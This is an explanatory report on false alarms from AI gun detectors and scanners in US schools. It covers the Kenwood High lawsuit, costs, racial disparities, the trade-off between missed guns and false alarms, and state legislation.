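These arguments justify removing a post quickly, and perhaps suspending its author, but they are weaker grounds for a permanent ban without an appeal. A suspended user can't post while a reviewer looks at the case, so a careful review adds little danger for other users. The Board suggested a long but temporary suspension for serious violations with mitigating circumstances, an option Meta's rules don't currently offer. A police report is harder to undo than a suspension or a ban. Google could have quickly returned Mark's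 account, but it couldn't withdraw the investigation.

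## Who pays for false alarms?

When Google mistook a father's medical photographs for abuse images, he lost his account and police investigated him, but Google faced almost no consequences. Whoever sets a detector's threshold rarely bears all the consequences of its false alarms. Here, a false alarm means any alert, or any response to one, when there was no threat, because even an alert that goes no further takes up somebody's time.

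### The people flagged

When officers pointed their guns at Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School, he wondered "am I gonna die or are they gonna kill me", according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). In a news report reposted by the police union FOP Lodge 4 (2025), he said officers made him lean over the front of a patrol car while they searched him, then had him sit by the road.

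According to Simpson, the students say in their lawsuit that one officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". A frightened teenager might well run, and an officer who believes the teenager has a gun might shoot.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Banner that a month later Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says all four have flashbacks and nightmares and react when they see police. Engel has an interest in showing harm, but Baltimore County Public Schools also expected the effects to last and promised counselling for the students and staff involved "for the foreseeable future".

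Research on police stops suggests that such reactions are common. In *Police Stops Among At-Risk Youth* (2019), Dylan Jackson and colleagues analysed answers from 918 American teenagers whom police had stopped. Those who described more intrusive stops, with searches, threats or force, reported more distress and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Juan Del Toro and colleagues (2019) surveyed mostly Black and Latino boys four times and found that those whom police had stopped reported breaking the law more often 6, 12 and 18 months later, after allowing for earlier offending. Distress explained part of the link. Neither study assigned stops at random, so the teenagers' circumstances may explain some of the differences, and neither looked at stops caused by software.

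A lockdown affects the whole school. One in five American students has been through one by middle school, according to a study described in Education Week. Most lockdowns have nothing to do with AI, and there is more research on drills than on lockdowns over false alarms. Mai ElSherief and colleagues (2021) compared social media posts from the communities of 114 schools in the 90 days before and after active-shooter drills. Signs of stress and anxiety rose by 42% and signs of depression by 39%. A false alarm could frighten students more than a drill does, because students usually know when they are in a drill, but those hiding in the band room in Florida had no way to know that the supposed rifle was a clarinet.

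Most false alarms delay the person flagged by only a few seconds at a scanner, but the same people may face that delay again and again. If a scanner flags 5% of entries at random, each student gets stopped about nine times in a 180-day school year. If a particular kind of binder or instrument case sets it off, the same one student in 20 could get stopped every morning while the others never do.

### What schools and taxpayers pay

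Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million over three years, or about $5,300 per school per year. Matthews reports that the inspector general found the district allocated $560,000 a year, about $5.09 per student, for Omnilert's monitoring service. Walk-through scanners cost far more per school, mainly because someone has to stand beside them. The table compares Baltimore County with two districts that bought Evolv scanners. The figures for Granite, Utah, come from KSL, and those for Rockford, Illinois, come from NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

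| | Baltimore County | Granite | Rockford |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Cameras in 165 schools | Scanners at Hunter High School | Scanners in five high schools |
| Price | $2.6 million for three years | $280,000 for four years | More than $2.5 million |
| Staff | $560,000 a year for monitoring | $250,000 a year for guards | No figure |
| Weapons found | No figure | No figure | Five knives |
| Cost per weapon found | Unknown | Unknown | More than $500,000 |

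Granite would pay $1.28 million over the full lease, 78% of it for guards. The district called staffing its "biggest pain point". In neighbouring Salt Lake City, the school board stopped paying for scanner staff, and only West High School kept its scanners. Existing employees now run them and have less time for their other work.

Rockford's cost per knife is a poor measure of whether the scanners are worth buying. It covers only the knives found by late 2024 and may leave out guards' wages. It also ignores deterrence. If the scanners persuaded every student to leave knives at home, they would find none, and the cost per knife would be infinite.

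The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million in 2023. At that value, Rockford's spending on scanners would be justified if it had about a one-in-five chance of preventing a death, leaving aside injuries and the harm from false alarms. A district would still have to ask whether counsellors or ordinary guards could do more with the same money.

Contracts do not list the time students lose. If a queue delays 1,000 students by three minutes each morning, they lose a combined 50 hours.

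These costs matter more if states require detectors. In March 2026 Georgia's legislature was considering a mandate, and supporters said districts could pay for it from existing safety grants. Gretchen Walton, an assistant superintendent in Cobb County, replied that many districts had already committed that money to school police. Evolv's figures imply a fee of $18,500 a year per scanner, so one scanner in each of Cobb County's 109 schools would cost about $2 million a year, not counting staff. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that running such systems properly takes "an enormous amount of manpower".

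### Police time and tired responders

False alarms from gun-detection cameras seem to take up little police time. If each of the eight officers at Kenwood spent an hour on the call, it took the equivalent of one officer's working day. At the rate estimated earlier of fewer than 50 calls in two years, such responses would take at most 25 working days a year. Some calls probably take longer, such as the one to Parkville High School, where police searched the building (Gwilliam, 2025, *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*).

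Gunshot sensors take up more time because they raise far more alerts. In June 2023, New York officers spent 427 hours on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, about the work of two and a half full-time officers. That is a small share of a force of more than 30,000, and some of those alerts were probably real shots.

It is harder to put a dollar value on the danger to officers and bystanders. Police drive fast to a reported gunman and arrive expecting to be shot at. The Chicago officer who fired toward a boy with a firework may have expected the same.

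Repeated false alarms could also slow the response to a real one. No published study seems to have tested this with AI gun alerts, but people do react this way to other warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions by the share of tornado warnings that had proved false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people. Police have also lost patience with burglar alarms, and in 2000 Salt Lake City's force stopped answering them unless someone at the scene had confirmed a problem.

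Evidence from gunshot sensors suggests the opposite. New York officers reached ShotSpotter alerts faster than 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, even though they confirmed only 13% of the alerts as shootings that month. But dispatchers may receive the alerts sooner than the calls, so the faster arrivals don't show that officers hurried as much as they would have with a more reliable system.

### What a mistake costs the vendor

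A vendor on a fixed subscription earns the same fee whether its alerts are right or wrong. If Omnilert's reviewers dismiss 171 harmless objects a day from Baltimore County and spend 30 seconds on each, the work takes them less than an hour and a half. Forwarding a harmless object can take the company even less work, because school staff and perhaps police then do the checking. In New York, SoundThinking even benefits from false alarms, because each one raises its performance score under its contract.

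Some buyers have recovered part of their costs from the vendor. Hempfield's school district will get a refund for the Wi-Fi sensors it switched off. Schools can also cancel their contracts, although the best-known cancellation followed a missed weapon rather than a false alarm. Utica cancelled its Evolv contract after the stabbing at Proctor High School.

Evolv's false claims about its scanners have probably cost it more than the scanners' false alarms. When it settled with the FTC in 2024, the company was also cooperating with an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and facing a lawsuit from investors who said it had overstated what the scanners could do.

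Lawsuits like the one over Kenwood could change these incentives, since the SAFETY Act's limits on liability don't cover false alarms.

### The Kenwood lawsuit

Allen and three teammates filed *Allen, et al. v. Omnilert, et al.* in Baltimore County's Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. All four are Black, and some have since left the school system. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and two law firms represent them. The middle column of the table contains allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

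| Defendants | What the students allege | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | It provided its gun-detection service negligently | It apologized, defended its review process and said it would respond in court |
| The school board and school officials, including the principal | They lacked adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert | The district won't comment on the case but continues to use Omnilert in all its schools |
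| Baltimore County and police officials | Officers unlawfully stopped and searched the students | Before the lawsuit, police defended the original alert process but acknowledged problems with how staff handled the cancellation |

The students also allege false arrest and false imprisonment. They want compensation, punitive damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. If the county or school board has to pay, taxpayers will bear much of the cost, directly or through insurance premiums.

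In their complaint, the students allege that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That seems overstated, because the district had a procedure and used it to cancel the alert within two minutes. The narrower claim that the procedure was inadequate is stronger, because the inspector general found that staff could overlook a cancellation and pass the alert to police.

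*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) adds that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. They must have expected some, because the system relies on people to reject doubtful images. That knowledge would make it harder for the district to excuse a weak procedure for cancelling alerts.

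Omnilert told TMZ that what happened to the students should never have happened, and that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). WCBM reports that it also said "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The company can argue that the police came because of the principal's later report, not its own alert. The students can answer that its reviewers forwarded a picture of a harmless object, and that someone was likely to act on it eventually.

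For the police, much may depend on what the officers knew. American law lets an officer briefly detain someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that officers may rely on a bulletin from colleagues who had reasonable suspicion when they issued it. Otherwise the stop is unlawful, but the officers who made it may be able to defend themselves by showing that they acted in good faith. At Kenwood, a police representative had helped cancel the alert, but the officers who arrived had a report of a person with a weapon. The case for searching the other three students was weaker still, because the alert concerned an object in Allen's hand.

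### Can software that ignores race burden groups unequally?

Before the lawsuit, the inspector general had received complaints that Omnilert's software targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. The office concluded that the system "did not show any bias" because it analyses moving objects without regard to race or gender. Omnilert now cites that finding in its defence.

Davis, Allen's grandfather, still believes bias played a part. He doubts that the technology works well on dark-skinned people, and he asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. The Baltimore newspaper AFRO reported that civil rights groups, including the Randallstown NAACP, called the incident a case of systemic bias and asked for audits of the AI.

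The inspector general's reasoning doesn't settle Davis's first point, because software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A gun detector does a different job and might show no such gap. Omnilert could find out by comparing how often its software wrongly flags students with different skin tones in similar light. Davis's second point is about the principal's judgment, which testing the software couldn't assess.

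A detector that makes mistakes equally often for everyone can still burden one group more because of where it is installed. Suppose two schools have 1,000 students each, and one is 80% Black and the other 20% Black. If only the first installs a scanner with a 4% false positive rate, about 40 students a day set off false alarms, and 32 of them are Black. Black students then get 80% of the false alarms, although they make up half of the students across the two schools.

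Where detectors are placed can't explain the Kenwood case, since every Baltimore County school has Omnilert, but it matters elsewhere. Jason Nance's *Student Surveillance, Racial Inequalities, and Implicit Racial Bias* (2017) found that American schools with more students of colour were more likely to combine measures such as metal detectors, guards and random searches, even after allowing for crime and disorder. Blad reports that no federal agency tracks where schools use AI detectors. Wired found in 2024 that almost 70% of people living in neighbourhoods with a ShotSpotter gunshot sensor were Black or Latino.

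False alarms can burden some students more than others if schools respond unequally. In the 2017–18 school year, Black students made up about 15% of enrolment in American public schools but 29% of the students whom schools referred to police, according to federal data. National Center for Youth Law's *Civil rights organizations allege racial discrimination in Rockford Public Schools* describes a federal complaint that the district discriminated by race when it referred students to police over minor disciplinary matters. These are allegations, not findings, and they don't concern scanners. But if they are true, the same false alarm could lead to a bag search for one student and a police record for another.

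None of these figures shows the race of people whom AI weapon detectors wrongly flagged. They suggest that the burden is probably unequal, but not by how much.

Unequal installation can also reflect unequal danger. Black Americans are far more likely than white Americans to die in gun homicides, so a city that puts sensors where shootings are most common will put many of them in Black neighbourhoods. Those residents then get most of the false alarms, but also much of the benefit if the sensors help victims.

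### Weapons found and students reassured

Some students want the detectors. After a gunman killed four people at Apalachee High School in Georgia in September 2024, the school installed an AI detection system, and students tearfully told lawmakers that it made them feel safe coming to school. One of them, Daria, said of the gunman, "There was nothing to stop him."

Parents at Hunter High School disagreed about its scanners. Heidi Christensen usually felt "really good that they're here", partly because students know it won't be easy to bring in a weapon. Jennifer Hunt thought the school was no safer, and said students could get things past the scanners by holding their backpacks differently.

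The systems do find guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's AI system identified six real firearms. In Baltimore County, councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him cases where Omnilert helped prevent "bad outcomes". Taking even one loaded pistol out of a school could spare students far more harm than many bag searches cause, but it wouldn't compensate a student whom police had held at gunpoint.

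Reassurance is also a benefit, but it is a poor guide to how well a detector works, because students can't see the guns it misses. Abigail Hankin and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 years of research on metal detectors in schools and found too little evidence to say whether they reduced violence. Some of the studies suggested that detectors made students feel less safe, but this is hard to interpret because schools often install detectors where students already have reason to be afraid.

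## What reduces false alarms, and does it mean missing real threats?

A school can cut false alarms by raising a detector's threshold, but the detector will miss more guns. Other remedies require time, money or staff instead. Here, a false alarm is any response to an alert when there was no threat, from a ten-second bag search to a stop at gunpoint.

### When an alert justifies a response

A reviewer should forward a doubtful picture when the chance of a real gun exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm done by a false alarm and *M* the harm done by a miss. The same rule applies to any later response by a school or police force. But *F* is larger for more forceful responses, so the vendors' preference for acting on the slightest doubt makes sense only for mild ones. The table uses 1,000 for *M* and an assumed value of *F* for each of four mistaken responses.

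| Response | Assumed cost if there is no gun | Respond if the chance of a real gun is above |
|---|---|---|
| A guard searches a bag at the door | 0.01 | 0.001% |
| A staff member finds the student and looks | 1 | 0.1% |
| The school locks down | 20 | 2% |
| Armed officers stop the student at gunpoint | 100 | 9% |

An analyst who is 99% sure that an object is a clarinet should therefore ask someone to look, but the remaining 1% doesn't justify a lockdown or an armed stop. If a school put the harm of a miss at 10,000, a 1% chance would be barely enough to justify either response. That figure should be the average harm across all the guns a detector misses, and most students who bring a gun to school never fire it.

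The rule compares responding with doing nothing, but staff can often look first and call the police if the gun is real. Suppose the look always gives the right answer and the delay does harm *D* when there is a gun. With the table's figures, sending armed officers at once is better only if the chance of a real gun exceeds 99 / (99 + *D*), where 99 is how much more harm a mistaken armed stop does than a mistaken look. The cut-off would be 50% if a two-minute delay did a tenth as much harm as missing the gun altogether, and 17% if it did half as much. Once somebody has heard shots, the chance is close to 100% and nobody should wait to look.

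### The pistol that Nashville's cameras missed

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed his 16-year-old classmate Josselin Dayana Corea Escalante, wounded Antonyous Henin and then killed himself. The district had spent about $1 million on gun-detection software from Omnilert, according to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, but the software raised no alert before the shooting.

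The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. In a statement published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert said the school ran the software on about a quarter of its cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. As far as the company knew, the student had hidden the pistol until he used it. The cafeteria camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns, so the software could recognize a gun in plain view.

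No threshold would have caught the pistol if Omnilert is right, but a lower one might have if the district is right, because a distant gun gets a low score. Neither account supports raising the threshold. A higher threshold first misses guns that are far away, half hidden or visible only for a moment, and a student who pulls a pistol from a jacket may never give the camera a better view.

A system can also miss more guns than its software fails to recognize, because some guns never appear on a monitored camera before the shooting starts. Suppose 40% of gunmen show a weapon to a monitored camera before they shoot, and the software flags 90% of those weapons. The school would then get warning of 36% of attacks. If it raised the alert threshold so that the software flagged only 60% of those weapons, it would get warning of 24%.

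Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that such systems have "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting, because attackers usually reveal a weapon just before they use it. That is too sweeping. Sean Braisted, a district spokesman, noted that some attackers carry a gun openly from outside, as in the 2023 shooting at Nashville's Covenant School, where six people died. Dave Fraser, Omnilert's chief executive, said the software detects a visible gun in under a second and usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds. A warning that fast could help when a gunman has to cross a car park, but it would have been of little use in the Antioch cafeteria.

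The district responded by putting Omnilert's software on more cameras and installing Evolv's walk-through scanners, first at Antioch as a pilot and later in all its middle and high schools. This should catch more guns, and the scanners found one in a student's backpack in March 2026, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. If a school expanded the software from a quarter of its cameras to all of them at the same threshold, its reviewers would have roughly four times as many harmless objects to dismiss.

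Henin's lawsuit may help settle who is responsible for gaps in coverage. The lawsuit also names System Integrations, a Tennessee company, and accuses it of negligence in installing, configuring and testing the system, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

### When false alarms cause misses

Turning down a scanner's sensitivity makes it miss more weapons, as the school safety consultant Kenneth Trump told Blad. But when the scanner does raise an alarm, staff find a gun only if somebody searches the bag properly.

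In Insurance Journal's *Georgia Could Become First State With Weapons Detection in All Public Schools* (2026), Nikita Ermolaev of IPVM said that after 99 false alarms over laptops and binders, a guard will naturally assume the next one is harmless too, which can let a gun or knife through.

Guards could therefore find more guns with the scanner at a less sensitive setting. Suppose 100 guns come through a gate over several years. At a high setting the scanner flags 95, but guards worn down by constant alarms find only 60% of those, or 57 guns. At a lower setting it flags 85, and guards who search far fewer bags find 80% of those, or 68 guns. These figures are invented, and a school with enough guards might do better at the high setting. A school could test this by having an adult carry a dummy pistol through at unannounced times and recording whether the scanner flagged it and whether the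 guard found it.

The number of guns that staff find doesn't show which setting is better. Atlanta's school district spent more than $4 million on new scanners for its middle and high schools in 2021. Its police chief, Ronald Applin, told Insurance Journal that guns found in the schools had fallen from 32 the year before to four "so far this year". Students may have brought fewer guns, or the scanners may have missed more of them than the old metal detectors did. The second count also covered only part of a year.

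A good setting can't make up for a weak procedure either. In April 2024 a student walked through the metal detectors at a Dallas high school and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed "human error". Blad reports that a year later another student shot and wounded four people at the same school after a classmate let him in through a locked side door.

### Making the software harder to fool

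Engineers can reduce false alarms without simply raising the threshold, but most of their methods still lose some guns.

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to train the detector on phones, wallets and other objects that resemble weapons, though this left Olmos and colleagues' early detectors missing most pistols. Better software misses fewer, but a detector that has learned to ignore clarinets needs a clearer view of a rifle before flagging it, and a distant camera may not provide one.

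Requiring a detection in several frames before raising an alert removes brief mistakes but takes time. A system that checked one frame per second would need five seconds to collect five frames. The rule can also miss guns that appear briefly. Suppose the software recognizes a pistol in 70% of frames, its errors in different frames are unrelated, and the pistol is in view for ten frames. The chance of five detections in a row is then only 42%. Alerting after any three detections in ten frames would catch the pistol 99.8% of the time, but it would also cause more false alarms from lookalikes.

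Two kinds of sensor can check each other. Suppose a camera and a scanner each flag 90% of guns and 4% of harmless people, and their errors are again unrelated.

| Rule | Guns flagged | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 90% | 4% |
| Alert only if both agree | 81% | 0.16% |
| Alert if at least one does | 99% | 7.8% |

Requiring the camera and the scanner to agree cuts false alarms by a factor of 25 but nearly doubles the number of missed threats. In a real school it would miss many more, because a camera can't see a gun in a backpack, so the rule would throw away almost every correct scanner alert about a hidden gun.

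The method works better when both sensors can detect the same event. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) describes indoor gunshot detectors that analyse sound and infrared light. A slammed locker makes a bang but no muzzle flash, so a detector that required both signals wouldn't raise an alarm. But such a detector can't warn anyone before the first shot.

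A second program that re-examines each alert also misses some real guns. The scanner in the earlier example flags 95 of 100 guns and 399,996 harmless entries out of 10 million. Suppose a second program rejects 80% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones. About 80,000 false alerts remain, and precision rises from 1 in 4,211 to about 1 in 890, but the number of missed guns rises from 5 to about 10. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alert. Guards who only have to look inside a bag may prefer to search all 400,000 and find the five extra guns, but both numbers of alerts are far too many for sending armed officers.

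### Looking before sending police

A graded response keeps the early steps mild because alerts will often be wrong. A reviewer who sees a doubtful object could first check other cameras, then ask staff who the student is, and call armed police once somebody has confirmed a gun or heard a shot. Charles County's security team already works much like this. Maryland's school safety centre, which surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems, concluded that no detector identifies weapons with complete accuracy and that a person must therefore verify every alert.

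This remedy needn't miss any guns, because the detector keeps its low threshold. But it delays the response and may endanger the person who goes to look. Checking through cameras reduces that danger but takes longer if the student has moved out of view. A school can shorten the delay by sending police at once with a clear warning that nobody has confirmed there is a gun, as long as dispatchers can reach the officers with corrections, as they did in the Florida clarinet case.

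The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026), a January draft, would bar schools from suspending students or referring them to police based solely on surveillance data "without independent human investigation and consideration of context". The draft covers message-monitoring software as well as cameras, so staff would have to investigate a flagged joke before reporting the student who wrote it to police.

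The draft bill is less clear about apparent guns. It would let schools give police a student's information when serious physical harm is imminent, and a new gun alert might seem to qualify. But another clause bans referrals based only on surveillance data. A school that read the bill strictly would wait for an investigation, while one that feared a shooting would call police immediately. Lawmakers could resolve this by specifying how much checking is enough in an emergency, such as having a second person look at live video.

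Cancellations must also reach everyone who received the alert. The inspector general's recommendations for Baltimore County included replacing text messages with a single app. The Baltimore Banner reports that county police also planned to remind school officers of their after-hours procedures, because the officer at Kenwood had called the local precinct. Of all these remedies, a reliable cancellation message adds the least risk of missing a real gun, because it doesn't change which guns the software flags. But if the people who cancel alerts dismiss a real gun, a principal who might have called the police will now stand down, so principals still need a quick way to tell the security office that they disagree.

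### Trying a system before buying it

Maryland's school safety centre warns that a walk-through detector's ability to find weapons, particularly small knives, depends on its sensitivity setting. A school therefore learns more from a trial at its own entrances than from a vendor's results in another building.

*While Georgia's HB 1023 Did Not Pass the Senate*, a blog post by the scanner maker Xtract One, recommends trying a system at a single entrance before buying it for a whole district. The company wants to sell scanners, but this advice could cost it sales if a trial goes badly, as the Wi-Fi trial at Hempfield did. The post also argues that districts that buy in a hurry tend to let their standards slip within months.

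A trial delays protection if the system works, and it takes staff time. Maryland's districts said each lane needs at least two people, and three or four at an entrance would be ideal. To measure misses as well as false alarms, testers would have to carry weapons or realistic dummies through the system at the same setting, preferably when students are away.

After buying a system, a district could publish the system's errors. It should report misses and false alarms together, because a vendor judged only on false alarms could improve its score by raising the alarm threshold, even if the system then missed more threats. New York's gunshot-sensor contract has the opposite problem, since it penalizes misses but not false alarms.

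### What states have tried to require

In February 2026, Georgia's House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required weapon detection in every public school. Chuck Efstration, the Republican majority leader, had proposed it after the Apalachee High School shooting. The Senate tabled the bill on 31 March, and it died two days later, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1023* (2026).

The House committee's draft of the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1023* (2026) would have required a detection system at all main entrances from July 2027. A later Senate committee draft, the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 1023* (2026), moved the date to January 2028 and allowed detection by "electronic, analytical, visual, olfactory, or other means", which would apparently have included trained dogs. Neither draft set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate, or required testing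 or reporting, so a school could have complied with a gate that stopped every laptop or missed most pistols.

Price might have determined whether it bought detectors with or without AI. Maryland's districts reported paying an average of about $100,000 for each walk-through detector with AI and $17,500 for each one without. Georgia gives each school $50,000 a year for safety, according to Insurance Journal, though Xtract One puts the figure at nearly $69,000.

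Efstration argued that nobody refuses to secure a courthouse because people might be at risk in other ways, and that schools deserve the same protection. Daria Lezczynska, a student at Apalachee, said that with screening the gunman's rifle would never have reached the hallways. She may well be right, since a rifle contains far more metal than a knife or small pistol. These are reasons to screen students, but not to skip testing whether the screening works.

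Blad reports that lawmakers in South Carolina and Rhode Island proposed similar mandates, neither of which had reached a full vote by late March, and that a Tennessee legislator proposed grants for pilot programs. Four other states have approached detectors differently.

| State | Measure | What it asks about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Law signed in April 2026 | School leaders must report each change to a detection system within 24 hours |
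| Maryland | Law signed in May 2025 | The state must study detection methods and request any existing assessments |
| Minnesota | Bill in committee in April 2026 | A formal evaluation of a pilot |
| Washington | Committee draft, January 2026 | A human investigation before discipline or a police referral |

Arizona's law lets a school board authorize its superintendent to modify a weapon detection system without asking the board first, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2370*. If "modify" includes changing the sensitivity, a superintendent could respond to a missed knife or many false alarms the same day. The board could use the dates in the 24-hour reports to compare the number of alerts before and after each change, but the law doesn't require anyone to report the alerts.

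Maryland's law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), comes closer to addressing how well detectors work by requiring the school safety centre to request any available assessment of each technology's efficacy and bias. It doesn't require vendors to have such an assessment or anyone to carry out a new test. Information from the centre's evaluations of school systems is also exempt from public records law. The interim report gives no detection rates or false positive rates and leaves technical detail to a final report due on 1 December 2026.

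Minnesota's bill would pay for a pilot of AI threat detection and, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minnesota Lawmakers Advance AI School Surveillance Pilot*, exclude schools that already use comparable systems. Excluding them would make it easier to compare each school before and after installation. Even so, in *HF3753/SF3901 Funds AI Surveillance Technologies in Minnesota Schools* (2026), the advocacy groups Twin Cities Innovation Alliance and NOTICE Coalition urged lawmakers to reject the bill. They asked whether independent testers had evaluated the product in real conditions and how many false positives and false negatives it produced.

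The groups' letter also says a detection failure at Antioch resulted in the loss of students' lives. That goes beyond the evidence, because the gunman seems to have revealed his pistol only as he began to shoot. Good test results would not satisfy the groups either, because the bill also permits predictive analytics, which they fear schools would use to profile students by race or disability. A pilot limited to detecting weapons would avoid that objection, and a legislature could still require it to publish the error rates the groups asked for.
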